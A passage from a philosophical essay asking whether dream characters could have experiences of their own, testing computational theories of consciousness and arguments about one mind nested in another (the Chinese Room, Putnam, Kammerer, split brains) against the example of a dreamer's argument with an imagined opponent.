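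*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the group followed this in 2025 with an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which presents the method more formally and argues that it can also accommodate non-computational theories. Campero had meanwhile catalogued indicators for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. The triumph that Johnson's opponent may have felt would be one such experience.

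Applying such a list to a dream character is awkward because the dreamer's brain already has most of the listed features, so we need to know whether any of them belong to the character. For example, the opponent *had* a workspace if Johnson's brain ran a separate one for him. He *borrowed* one if Johnson's own workspace served both of them. Johnson's brain *only represented* him as having one if it portrayed him as thinking things over when nothing was doing that thinking.

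### Seeing, predicting and having a place in the scene

Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, is mainly a theory of vision. Signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas, which pick out features such as edges and colours. If the stimulus is strong or important enough, higher areas then send signals back to lower ones. This feedback separates objects from their background and organises them into a scene. According to the theory, the person doesn't consciously see anything until this stage. In masking experiments, a second image follows the first so quickly that people don't see the first one, although it can still influence what they do next. Lamme takes such results as evidence that the forward sweep isn't enough for conscious vision.

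Johnson's visual system presumably organised a scene that included the opponent, which would explain why Johnson saw him. For the opponent to see Johnson, Johnson's brain would have had to organise a second scene from the other side of the room. That would take far more processing than producing an upside-down drawing.

If a brain did build the second scene, however, this theory would be the hardest to use as an argument against the character having experiences. It requires neither attention nor the prefrontal cortex, and activity in a fairly small region can be enough. It also does little to settle whose experience it would be, which might just be Johnson's own experience of an odd view of himself. Supporters can add background conditions, since, as Butlin and colleagues note, it is doubtful that visual areas kept alive in a dish would see anything. But if the theory covers only vision and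 leaves those conditions open, it can't settle whether dream characters have experiences. Lamme has also suggested that feedback matters because of the particular receptors and neurotransmitters it recruits, but a dreaming brain has those too.

Predictive processing is a broader framework in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals at several levels, compares the predictions with what arrives, and uses the errors to revise its model of the world. Some supporters call it a theory *for* consciousness rather than *of* it, because it doesn't by itself distinguish conscious systems from unconscious ones. It therefore adds only a modest requirement to the list, that perception should work by predictive coding.

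Johnson's brain made predictions about the opponent in his dream. It may also have represented what the opponent expected, for instance that Johnson would have no answer. But representing an expectation is different from making predictions and correcting them. The opponent had expectations of his own only if something in the brain predicted the scene from his point of view, got it wrong, and changed as a result. The brain could have made him look surprised without doing any of this.

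Other accounts centre on a model of the self. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argues that the midbrain, with parts of the basal ganglia, combines information about where an animal is, how it is moving and what its body needs into a single model of the animal in its surroundings. He thinks this model, which the animal uses to choose its actions, is enough for experience. McDermott's account of a robot with a symbol for itself is broadly similar.

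On Merker's account, the opponent seems to be an object in Johnson's model. The model doesn't have to be accurate, since Johnson was in bed while his brain placed him in an argument. But it has one centre and serves the needs of one body. For the sleeper with the blood-pressure cuff, pressure on his own leg became an injury to someone else's. If the model assigned the damage to another figure in the scene, perhaps nobody felt it. For the injured man to feel it, the sleeper's brain would have needed a second model centred on him, in which the state of his leg affected what he did next.

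### Representing someone's anger

Higher-order theories start from the idea that when you are in a conscious state, you are aware of being in it. To be aware of something you have to represent it, so conscious states require representations of your own mental states. For example, a visual state that represents a red apple is first-order, while a state that represents you as seeing a red apple is higher-order.

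The theory requires a representation of one's own mental state. Even if Johnson's brain represented the opponent as angry, that alone would not make the opponent's anger conscious, just as my noticing that you are angry does not make your anger conscious.

In a dream it is harder to say what "own" means, because everything is in one brain. Suppose that Johnson's brain contained something like anger belonging to the opponent, and a second state that represented the anger. The second state would look like the opponent's awareness of his own anger if it made him check himself before he said something unforgivable, but like Johnson's awareness of somebody else's anger if it only made Johnson more careful.

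According to perceptual reality monitoring theory, a recent and more specific computational version, perceptions are conscious when an automatic monitor labels them as reliable. Activity in perceptual areas can come from the world or from memory, imagination, dreaming or random noise. The monitor separates the reliable activity from the rest and passes the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. In most dreams the monitor presumably mislabels the scene as real. A lucid dreamer knows the scene isn't real, but it can still look real, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who have measured them.

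On this theory, the opponent would have needed his own perceptual activity, a monitor to sort it, and a set of beliefs that could all bear on one another in order to see Johnson. When Johnson's monitor labelled the opponent's face as real, this helped Johnson see the opponent but did not help the opponent see Johnson.

In 2006, Lau and Passingham found two masking conditions in which people identified shapes equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen the shape rather than guessed. Higher-order theorists conclude that experience can change while performance stays the same. If they are right, neither the opponent's wit nor other characters' bad arithmetic is good evidence about whether they had experiences.

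### One workspace and two subjects

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, describes a mind as a collection of specialised modules that work in parallel. They compete to place information in a workspace that can hold only a little at a time. When a representation wins, a widespread network of neurons suddenly begins to code for it, a change that supporters call ignition. The information becomes available to all the modules, and according to the theory, this broadcast makes a state conscious.

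Butlin and colleagues break this down into four requirements:

- specialised modules that can work in parallel;
- a workspace with limited capacity, and attention to select what enters it;
- broadcast of whatever is in the workspace to all the modules;
- attention that depends on the current state of the system, so that the workspace can consult one module after another in a complex task.

They illustrate the last requirement with someone planning a dinner party. The workspace holds the goal while the planner checks the fridge, recalls past meals and imagines how the guests will get on. An imagined guest who takes offence is the output of one of the modules, and it becomes part of the planner's thinking.

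Johnson's opponent may have worked in the same way. One or more modules unconsciously put together a retort. When it entered the workspace, it became available to Johnson's memory, emotions and speech, and he experienced it as a crushing remark from the other man. If so, the retort was never conscious for the opponent, because it was unconscious before it entered the workspace and conscious only for Johnson afterwards.

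This is a good argument, but it assumes that a state in the workspace can belong to only one subject. Suppose instead that two subjects shared the same broadcast, with some modules planning Johnson's replies and others planning the opponent's. Both groups of modules would receive whatever the workspace contained, so Johnson's mortification and the opponent's triumph would be equally available to both. Each subject would then have both feelings, and it is hard to see a reason to count two subjects rather than one.

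Someone who thinks the opponent was also a subject could argue that the difference lay in what the modules did with the broadcast. Butlin and colleagues point out that broadcasting arguably has two stages, selection for the workspace and uptake by the modules, and that it isn't clear which one makes a state conscious. If it is uptake, Johnson's modules could have taken up the retort as a humiliation while the opponent's took it up as a success. But the opponent's modules would amount to a subject only if they shared information with one another that they didn't share with Johnson's. Sharing information among modules is what a workspace does, so this proposal seems to require a second workspace.

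The dreamer and the character could also take turns using the workspace. This resembles what happened when Green found himself at the pink-haired woman's desk, hearing an inner monologue in her voice. Once her thoughts reached the workspace, Green was the one who had them. A workspace theorist can say that the dreamer became the character for a while, without supposing that the dreamer met another subject. The case would be less clear if the character's turns left memories the dreamer couldn't access. Tholey explains some forgotten dreams in a similar way.

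A single workspace shared by the dreamer and the characters may explain why characters so often knew how many fingers the dreamer was hiding. If the dreamer was conscious of the number, every module had access to it, including those that produced the character's answer. A character with its own workspace would not have received the number automatically. But the characters' poor arithmetic suggests that they could not direct the dreamer's workspace from one module to the next, even when they had access to its contents.

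The remaining possibility is that the opponent had a small workspace of his own. Butlin and colleagues list this among the theory's unsolved problems, because it is difficult to know what to make of systems with several workspaces, perhaps connecting overlapping sets of modules, or with workspaces that don't connect every module. In the neural version of the theory, the workspace is a widespread network that originates in the frontal and parietal areas. A second network would have needed access to language, memory and emotion without constantly triggering the first. Ignition is also all-or-nothing on this version, so a thought that only partly ignited would have given the opponent no experience at all, rather than a faint one.

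### Spare capacity in REM sleep

The brain's activity during dreams matters because a brain that is almost shut down could hardly run two workspaces. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (Ding, Wei and Xu, 2023) describes a measure of consciousness called the perturbational complexity index. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the electrical response at the scalp, and calculate how complex the pattern is. A single cutoff separates conscious from unconscious conditions, and REM sleep falls on the conscious side, along with wakefulness and ketamine anaesthesia. The survey also rates REM sleep with dreams as low in arousal but high in awareness, and propofol anaesthesia as low in both.

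So the dreaming brain is active enough to support at least one subject, which we already had good reason to believe. These results don't show whether it could support a second. The index gives one number for the cortex's response to a pulse, and a brain with two workspaces might score the same as a brain with one very active workspace. The high activity of the medial prefrontal cortex doesn't show this either, since one subject thinking hard about other people would also use that region.

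It is also unclear whether being cut off from the senses frees much capacity, since the visual system may be fully occupied with producing the dream's scenes. Evidence for a second workspace would have to be more specific, such as two simultaneous episodes of ignition, each spreading to modules that the other didn't reach.

### Attributing awareness and having it

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, developed attention schema theory. A brain receives far more signals than it can process, so the signals compete, and attention is the process by which a few of them win. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) proposes that a brain controls this process better if it has a simplified model of it, called the attention schema, just as it uses a model of the body to control movement. The schema leaves out neurons and competing signals. When a brain attending to an apple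 consults the schema, it finds only that it has somehow mentally taken hold of the apple, and concludes that it has a subjective experience of it.

The brain also models other people's attention, which complicates the question of dream characters. Graziano argues that attributing some form of awareness to others helps us predict what they will do, and that this ability comes from the same source as our claims about our own awareness. The superior temporal sulcus and the temporoparietal junction, two neighbouring regions towards the side of the brain, seem to be involved in both. Damage there can make people bad at interpreting others, and can also make them unaware of everything on one side of their surroundings.

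If awareness is something a brain attributes, and Johnson's brain attributed it to his opponent using the same machinery it used for Johnson himself, was the opponent aware? Princeton University's *Unpacking the toolkit of human consciousness* comes close to saying yes about Kevin, the toy orangutan Graziano uses as a ventriloquist's puppet in his talks. Audiences know Graziano is speaking but respond to Kevin as if he were aware of them. The article calls Kevin's consciousness "every bit as real" as theirs, though those are the university writer's words, not Graziano's.

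They can't be right if "real" means that Kevin has experiences. As Graziano, in *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness*, notes, people have attributed awareness to plants, rocks, rivers and empty space. If attribution were enough, a river would become conscious when somebody worshipped it, and perhaps stop when they lost their faith. The theory can avoid this by paying attention to what the model is for. Let $a_t$ be the state of a brain's attention at one moment, $\hat{a}_t$ its model of that state, and $x_t$ the incoming signals. The model helps to determine what the brain attends to next:

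$$a_{t+1} = g(a_t, \hat{a}_t, x_t).$$

On this reading, having awareness requires an attention process and a model that describes and helps control that same process, whereas attributing awareness requires only a model. My model of your attention helps me predict where you will look, but it isn't part of what controls your attention, and you may look somewhere else. If I attribute awareness to a river, there is no attention for my model to describe. Butlin and colleagues state the requirement in much the same way, as a predictive model that represents the current state of attention and enables control over it.

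The brain also keeps track of whose attention it is modelling, even though it uses overlapping regions to model one's own attention and other people's. *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* (Guterstam, Bio and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people in a brain scanner read stories about either themselves or someone else attending to an object. In some stories the person chose to attend, and in others the object drew their attention. The researchers could use activity in the left temporoparietal junction to tell, significantly better than chance, both which kind of attention a story described and whether it was about the reader or someone else.

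Dreams complicate the distinction between having awareness and attributing it in a way that puppets and rivers don't. When Johnson was awake, his model of a friend's attention could be wrong, because the friend's own brain controlled where the friend looked. In the dream, Johnson's brain controlled where his opponent looked, so his model of the opponent's attention may have produced the behaviour it would normally have predicted. If so, the model controlled something, and control was supposed to mark the distinction.

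It may have controlled only a picture of a man paying attention. In Graziano's theory, attention is a competition between signals for limited processing. Suppose the opponent glances at Johnson's trembling hand. If Johnson's brain then processes the hand more deeply in working out what the opponent will say, and does less processing of other things he might have noticed, something like attention is going on in the opponent. If the brain also uses a model of that competition to help steer it, the opponent has a schema of his own and meets the theory's requirement. If the glance is just part of the scene, Johnson's brain only represents the opponent as attentive.

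The second description seems more likely for most characters. Attention involves missing things, and characters who know what is behind the dreamer's back don't seem to miss much. But I see no reason in the theory why a very detailed dream couldn't meet the requirement, so the theory gives more reason to doubt the strong conclusion than the weak one.

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) presents attention schema theory as the view that phenomenal consciousness results from the brain's ability to build an attention schema. Graziano often describes his task in more deflationary terms, as explaining why a brain produces the claim that it has a "magical" inner feeling. On that approach, the question is what in the dream computed that it was itself aware. Johnson's brain computed that both Johnson and his opponent were aware. The opponent could even have said "I am aware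 of you", but Johnson's brain could have generated that sentence without any process that examined its own attention and concluded that it was aware.

The table gives the most likely verdict on the opponent under each theory.

| Theory | Requirement | Johnson's opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Feedback that organises a perceived scene | Had it only if the brain built a scene from his side |
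| Predictive processing | Sensory predictions that errors correct | Probably only represented as expecting things |
| Self-model (Merker) | A model of an agent and its needs, for choosing actions | Probably only an object in Johnson's model |
| Higher-order | Monitoring of one's own states | Probably only represented as self-aware |
| Global workspace | A limited workspace that broadcasts to all modules | Borrowed Johnson's, so the conscious thoughts were Johnson's |
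| Attention schema | A model that helps control one's own attention | Probably only represented as attentive |

### Whether the requirements are ad hoc

Five or six theories all let a computationalist deny that Johnson's opponent is a conscious subject, which may look suspicious. Perhaps people have chosen the requirements to exclude subjects they don't want to count.

Researchers developed computational theories of consciousness mainly to explain why people experience some things and not others, not to exclude dream characters. In a 2018 experiment, van Vugt and colleagues trained monkeys to look at one place if they saw a faint stimulus and at a default place if they didn't. Early visual activity tracked whether there had been a stimulus, while prefrontal activity tracked what the monkeys apparently saw, even when they responded to a stimulus that wasn't there. Workspace theorists cite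 this as evidence for their view.

The suspicion is more plausible when it concerns how to read a theory. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that most of these theories can be read so narrowly that only very specific features of human brains suffice, or so liberally that surprisingly simple systems qualify. It isn't clear that the evidence favours moderate readings, though they are attractive. A narrow reading of workspace theory would exclude the opponent for lacking the full human set of modules, and might exclude the mouse as well. A liberal reading might count any small network with a bottleneck and a broadcast as conscious, and a dreaming brain could contain several such networks.

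Choosing between theories raises the same problem. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, describe a field divided between sensory and cognitive theories, with evidence on both sides. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that verdicts about AI are arbitrary unless one can defend the theory behind them, and the same is surely true of verdicts about dream characters. A computationalist who preferred workspace theory to recurrent processing theory because it excluded more dream characters would be reaching an arbitrary verdict.

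A computationalist might say that the opponent had no real workspace because it would have reached only some of the modules in Johnson's head, and so would not have been global. But a similar problem arises in a case the computationalist cares about. If a computer runs a complete simulation of Johnson's brain alongside a payroll program, the simulated workspace doesn't reach the payroll program, so it isn't global to the machine. If that doesn't matter, "global" must mean available throughout the system that the workspace belongs to, and then the opponent's workspace could be global too, provided he had enough modules of his own. The computationalist can still say that he didn't have enough. That objection is about what Johnson's brain was doing, and it doesn't look ad hoc.

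Even a well-motivated list may not give us a probability. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* sets out the reasoning that the indicator method needs. If $C$ is the claim that a system is conscious and $I$ is the claim that it has some indicator, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid I)}{P(\neg C \mid I)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(I \mid C)}{P(I \mid \neg C)}.$$

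Suppose you start with odds of 1 to 99 that the opponent had experiences, and then learn that he had his own attention schema. The probability rises to about 9% if a schema is ten times as likely in conscious systems as in others, but only to about 2% if it is twice as likely. To find out which ratio is right, we would need cases in which we already knew whether the system had the indicator and whether it was conscious. The commentary makes this objection about machines, and nobody has such cases for dream characters either.

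Butlin and colleagues considered agency and embodiment partly because theories may fail to mention conditions that every human meets, such as having a body. As far as anyone knows, everyone who has taken part in a masking experiment also met the condition of not being part of somebody else's mind, so the experiments couldn't have shown whether that condition matters. They therefore don't support leaving it out of a theory, but a computationalist who wants to include it needs a reason from elsewhere.

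## Whether one brain can hold two subjects at once

Even if Johnson's brain gave his opponent everything the correct theory of consciousness requires, someone could reject the nesting premise and argue that the opponent was only ever part of Johnson and so was not a subject. A strict computationalist who said this would need to justify the exception. The best-known argument about one mind running inside another comes from someone who rejects computationalism.

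### The man who memorises the Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes, and he becomes so good at following them that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. If the writing includes a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burned, Searle can answer correctly that the man didn't eat it, without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

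Critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle responded by putting the whole system inside the man. The man memorises the rules and symbols, leaves the room, and does all the work in his head. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle argues that the system can't either, because everything in the system is now in him.

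A similar argument against experiences in dream characters has the same doubtful last step. Johnson felt no triumph and the opponent was entirely inside Johnson, so, the argument goes, there was no triumph. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* quotes Block's objection to Searle's original version, that Bill may never have sold uranium to North Korea even though Bill's company has. Memorising the rules reverses the inference, which now runs from the whole man to something inside him, but this is no safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which modules in our minds solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, though most people who can catch one have never heard of a tensor.

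David Cole in 1984 and Block in 1998 suggested that a man who had memorised the program would be like someone with multiple personalities. There would be two persons in one head, one who spoke only English and one who spoke only Chinese, and the first person's ignorance of Chinese would be no evidence about the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the general form of this answer the virtual mind reply. According to it, a running system can create an agent that is distinct from the system and from whoever operates it. (The encyclopedia lists Daniel Dennett among the defenders of the older reply, that the whole system understands.)

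Cole separates the two persons by asking more personal questions. Searle had in mind programs that answered a few questions about restaurants. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be Searle's. His memories, opinions and personality play no part in producing them, apart from his willingness to work hard. Cole adds a case in which one system answers questions in Chinese and Korean. The two sets of answers express different beliefs and memories, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language. One mind can't have both sets of traits, so if there are minds here, there are two, and neither is the operator's.

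That conclusion is conditional, as Cole recognises. If traits are incompatible, we have good reason not to attribute them all to one mind, but this doesn't establish that any mind has them. A novel can contain a clever Chinese speaker and a stupid English speaker, and we don't need two subjects inside the book to explain this.

Searle considered a version of the two-person answer in his original paper and thought it begged the question. The supposed Chinese subsystem knows only that one squiggle follows another, he wrote, while the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. In his view the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols. He also worried that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for a mind, his stomach might have one too.

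The worry about the stomach is a good reason to demand a strict account of implementation, but it doesn't refute the two-person answer. Each side can accuse the other of begging the question. Searle describes the Chinese subsystem as knowing only about squiggles because that is all *he* knows about the symbols, but whether something else in his head knows more is the question in dispute. The virtual mind reply establishes that Searle can't rule out a second mind by failing to find one through introspection, though it doesn't establish that one exists.

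Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, finds it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could create an understanding that never affects the consciousness of the person carrying it out. Christian Kaernbach tried to test the idea. In a 2005 paper, he described people who memorised the rules of a small arithmetic with letters in place of numbers, and he found no sign of a virtual mind that understood what the letters meant. This result is unsurprising, because a rule table that people can learn in an experiment is far simpler than a program that could hold a conversation, and no computationalist expects it to produce a person.

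So Johnson's failure to feel his opponent's triumph doesn't settle whether anyone felt it. But the answers to Cole's questions support a second mind less strongly in the opponent's case than in the Chinese speaker's. Johnson said on waking that he had supplied the opponent's wit, and presumably he also supplied the vocabulary and the knowledge of what would hurt. In the finger-guessing experiments, characters' answers reflected what the dreamer knew. The reason to count two minds in the memorised room is that the operator's beliefs and memories contribute nothing to the answers, but a dreamer's may contribute nearly everything to what a character says.

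### Simulating a person molecule by molecule

Searle could object that his Chinese subsystem is too simple to understand anything, since it only has to produce the right sentences. The drug case in *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* avoids this objection because the person in it works through a simulation of every molecule in a human being. Anyone who thinks such a simulation would have experiences on a computer has to explain why it wouldn't have them in a brain.

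The post's author uses the case to defend a practical rule. If one of the author's characters shows something like intense suffering, the author judges how bad it is by its effects on the character, never by the author's own feelings. A commenter who disagrees with most of the post accepts that, in the drug case, one conscious being could exist inside another's mind without the outer one sharing its experience.

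It is easy to underestimate what the case asks us to imagine. A human body contains more than $10^{27}$ molecules. If the person with the enhanced memory updated a billion of them every second, a single round would take

$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^{9}} = 10^{18} \text{ seconds},$$

or more than thirty billion years, and the simulated person would need an enormous number of rounds to finish a thought. Our sense that there could be nobody in there but the person doing sums comes from picturing a few pages of arithmetic. That isn't an argument that there would be somebody, but it is a reason to give the intuition little weight.

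Jerry Fodor suggested in 1991 that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no one in between who reads the symbol and decides to obey a rule. By that standard, neither Searle in his room nor the person on the drug runs a program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms he had received, and complained that Fodor offered no argument for it. But even if Fodor was right, his condition doesn't rule out dream characters. Nobody in Johnson's brain read a rule and chose to make the opponent smile. Neurons acting on other neurons produced the smile, as they did Johnson's own smiles.

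Dream characters therefore do better than the two imaginary minds on directness, but far worse on detail and separation. The Chinese speaker and the simulated human have complete sets of beliefs and memories because the people who invented the examples stipulated them. They also couldn't talk with their hosts, since each host sees only symbols or numbers. Johnson, by contrast, heard his opponent speak and answered him, and the two understood the same language, probably using the same areas of the brain. The imaginary cases are good evidence that being inside a host doesn't by itself prevent something from being a subject, but they don't show whether anything in a healthy dreaming brain is separate enough from its host to be one.

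### Rules that forbid nesting

Some philosophers have proposed that subjects can't contain other subjects. *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) presents two options for someone who wants to deny experience both to groups of people and to the parts of a person. Either individuals have some structural feature that groups and parts lack, or one subject can't contain another even where the structure is right. In the case of dreams, taking the first option means rejecting the implementation premise, and only the second means rejecting the nesting premise.

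Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, took the second option in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). He proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. The organism's functional organization is given by a table that lists, for each state and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of every next state and every movement. An organism can feel pain only if a table of the right kind describes it. Putnam added that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each have that kind of organization. The only purpose he gave for this condition was to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing in pain.

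In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) objects that Putnam's rule is a convenience with no argument behind it, "a danglingly unjustified exception" to an otherwise clean theory. He also repeats a counterexample from Block, in which extremely small conscious organisms get into your brain and each chooses to do the work of one neuron. You would behave the same way and say the same things about your experiences, but under Putnam's rule you would no longer feel anything.

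The rule has a stranger defect when applied to dreams, because it rules out pain in the whole but not in the parts. If Johnson's opponent had the organization that pain requires, Putnam's condition implies that Johnson, who contained him, couldn't feel pain. It doesn't imply that the opponent couldn't. We could instead infer that nothing inside Johnson had that organization, since he plainly could feel pain. But we would then be using a rule that Putnam introduced to deal with bees to decide what Johnson's brain was computing while he dreamed, and only evidence about the brain could settle that.

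The rule against nesting might also not apply here, because the dreamer may not be the whole brain. If one part of the brain's activity made up Johnson and another part made up the opponent, neither would contain the other. They would exist side by side, like the two persons Cole and Block find in the man who has memorised the Chinese Room.

François Kammerer worked out a more careful rule in reply to Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel had argued that materialists accept that rabbits have experiences and would accept the same of intelligent aliens, however odd their bodies. One of his examples is a mammoth-like species whose heads contain ten million interacting insects instead of neurons. He thinks materialists who accept that such creatures have experiences have no principled way to deny that the United States has them too. It takes in information, represents itself, and acts fairly intelligently,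 with people as its parts.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, adds an exception to whatever functional theory of consciousness one prefers. Take a whole whose organization would normally be enough for some conscious state. According to Kammerer it doesn't have that state if one of its parts plays a role in that organization that meets both of these conditions:

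- the part can play the role only by having conscious states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what it is or wishes about what it should do;
- if no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organization sufficient for the conscious state.

The United States meets both conditions, because it behaves as it does only because its citizens think about the United States. The creatures from Antares don't, since no insect knows it lives in a head, and simple unconscious parts could do an insect's job. Block's tiny organisms also leave you conscious, because an ordinary neuron could replace any of them. But if they conspired to make you talk about a theorem that no human could follow, Kammerer would say you had no conscious thoughts about the theorem, though you would hear yourself talking.

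Kammerer's rule doesn't exclude dream characters, for much the same reason as Putnam's. It only takes a conscious state away from a whole, and does so because a part is conscious. It wouldn't apply to Johnson either. His mortification needed somebody to appear to be beating him in an argument, and a brain can produce that appearance without a conscious opponent who thinks about Johnson, so the second condition fails. The theorem example does suggest that if a conscious opponent had thought up the retorts himself, Johnson may only have heard them, and was wrong to claim them as his own in the morning.

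Kammerer's reason for the rule is more useful than the rule itself for arguing that dream characters aren't conscious. He appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that one shouldn't assume more things than an explanation needs. On this principle, we should attribute consciousness to something only if we can't explain its behaviour by the mental states of other subjects. That is why nobody attributes consciousness to a puppet. If Johnson's own mind explains everything the opponent did, we don't need to assume a second subject.

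Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that if a lower-level explanation makes consciousness unnecessary in groups, it may also make it unnecessary in people. We could presumably explain everything a person does by describing their cells or molecules, without mentioning their experiences. If Kammerer applies the principle only where he wants to exclude something, it looks ad hoc. Schwitzgebel also notes that explanations in terms of the group are often simpler. For example, an army landed on one beach because it offered the clearest way to the capital, and explaining the landing by every sergeant's motives would be far more complicated.

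The last point applies poorly to dreams. The simplest explanation of a cartoon cat's behaviour is that it wants to catch the mouse, but the cat wants nothing. But the puppet comparison is also imperfect, because a puppeteer knows what the puppet will do, whereas the process that produced the opponent's retorts was hidden from Johnson. It was a mental state of his only in the sense that his brain carried it out, and the dispute is about whether everything his brain carried out belonged to him. Occam's razor makes it sensible to start by assuming there was one subject, but it doesn't settle how many subjects a brain has if a second process in it meets every requirement of our theory.

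Schwitzgebel raises a different problem with the case of Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and handles the video from one section of an ocean trench. On Monday Leo knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns of it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he feels depressed and nearly stops, but keeps going because he doesn't want the group to lose its sight of the trench. His thoughts about the group are now arguably required for his work, so by Kammerer's rule the group stops seeing that section. On Thursday he cheers up and the group sees the section again. The group processes the video in the same way all week. Kammerer could avoid this problem by being stricter about what counts as "required", but Schwitzgebel thinks that if he is too strict, nothing will meet the condition.

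A rule that did exclude dream characters would have a similar consequence. It would have to deny experience to the part because it lies inside a subject. Imagine a dreamer with a much larger brain than ours, in which one region runs a character in full detail and can keep going without the others. An anaesthetist then shuts down all the other regions. Under the rule, the character experiences nothing while it is inside a subject, but presumably begins to have experiences once that subject is gone, even though its own region works exactly as before. A philosopher could accept this, just as one could accept Joe's tepid pink in Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons. But a strict computationalist can't, because on that view the region's computation is enough to determine whether the character has experiences.

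Giulio Tononi's exclusion postulate, part of integrated information theory, rules out one conscious subject inside another, but the reasons for it depend on that theory, which isn't computational. A computationalist could borrow a similar rule from Putnam or Kammerer, but Putnam states no reason for his beyond convenience, Kammerer's reason is debatable, and neither designed his rule for a subject inside a brain. A computationalist who rejects the strong conclusion would do better to deny that our brains implement dream characters.

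### One stream of experience

The commenter who accepts the drug case, and who compared people to a robot that can run only one personality at a time, also has an objection to modelled people based on what the commenter's own brain can do, which doesn't rely on a rule about nesting. While feeling what a character feels, the commenter is less aware of the room and less able to think about other things. The commenter thinks the best explanation is that a human brain has only one set of some of the things an experience needs, and has to pause its own use of them to imagine being someone else. On this view, an imagined character gets the commenter's experiences for a while, whereas a nearby chicken has its own brain and can have experiences that nobody else shares.

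If this is right, a character cannot suffer unnoticed, because the only person who could suffer is the one imagining the character, who would know and could stop.

The post's author replies that arguments from embedding are too strong, since they would also rule out a human subject simulated inside a conscious AI. This is a good answer to the claim that whatever happens inside a mind must belong to that mind. The commenter's objection is that human brains lack enough of certain resources, and the commenter explicitly doesn't make the broader claim. An AI might have plenty of those resources, so the AI example can't refute the objection, at least as it applies to waking imagination.

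It needs some changes before it applies to dreams. The commenter's main evidence is the experience of having the character's feelings. But Johnson didn't have his opponent's feelings, since he was mortified while the opponent was supposed to be enjoying himself. Dreamers don't have most other dream characters' feelings either. They meet these characters from outside, and the characters frighten and contradict them. Green did take up a character's position when he found himself at the pink-haired woman's desk, as the commenter would expect, but Zadra and Green present this as an unusual event.

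So the one stream of experience that Johnson later reported had no triumph in it. Perhaps nobody felt triumph, or perhaps someone felt it in a second stream that Johnson didn't know about. We can't tell which from the commenter's report, because it describes a kind of imagining in which the question doesn't arise.

The argument from scarce resources still has some force, because a dreaming brain may have little capacity to spare. If triumph and mortification depend on the same emotional circuits, it is hard to see how a brain could produce both at full strength. There is also little need for the opponent to feel triumph, because Johnson would feel just as humiliated if the opponent only looked pleased.

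Lucid dreamers could test the claim about resources by counting slowly to thirty while a character stands still, then again while a character works out a sum or tells a long story. If characters draw on the dreamer's own attention and short-term memory, the dreamer should make more mistakes the second time. That result would fit the commenter's view, but the mistakes might also come from the character distracting the dreamer.

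### Split brains

The cases so far are imaginary or depend on introspection. There is also less direct evidence from medicine. The most famous comes from an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Patients recover surprisingly well and usually still seem to be one person.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found a way to show each half of the brain something different. What we see to the left of the point we are looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. When the experimenters briefly showed a picture of a spoon on the left, the patient would typically deny having seen anything, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. But the patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out a spoon by touch from a group of hidden objects. Sperry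 concluded that each patient had two streams of consciousness.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in 2017. They tested two patients who could tell that something had appeared, and roughly where, anywhere in their field of view, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But the patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues took this to mean that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious person. Gazzaniga and others answered that information may still pass between the hemispheres. One hemisphere might start a small movement of the eyes or face that the other can detect, and some pathways below the corpus callosum survive the operation. The dispute continues, and few such patients are left to test, because doctors now treat most epilepsy in other ways.

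If Sperry was right, one head can hold two subjects at once. That would refute the idea that each brain has only one subject, which is probably the most common reason for assuming that Johnson was the only subject in his dream. But each of Sperry's two subjects would have its own half of the brain, its own hand and its own half of the visual scene. A dream character has nothing comparable, and the dreamer's corpus callosum is intact. If Pinto and colleagues are right, a brain can remain one subject after losing the largest connection between its halves, so it would be surprising if a brain divided into two subjects every night with all its connections in place.

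### Dissociative identity disorder

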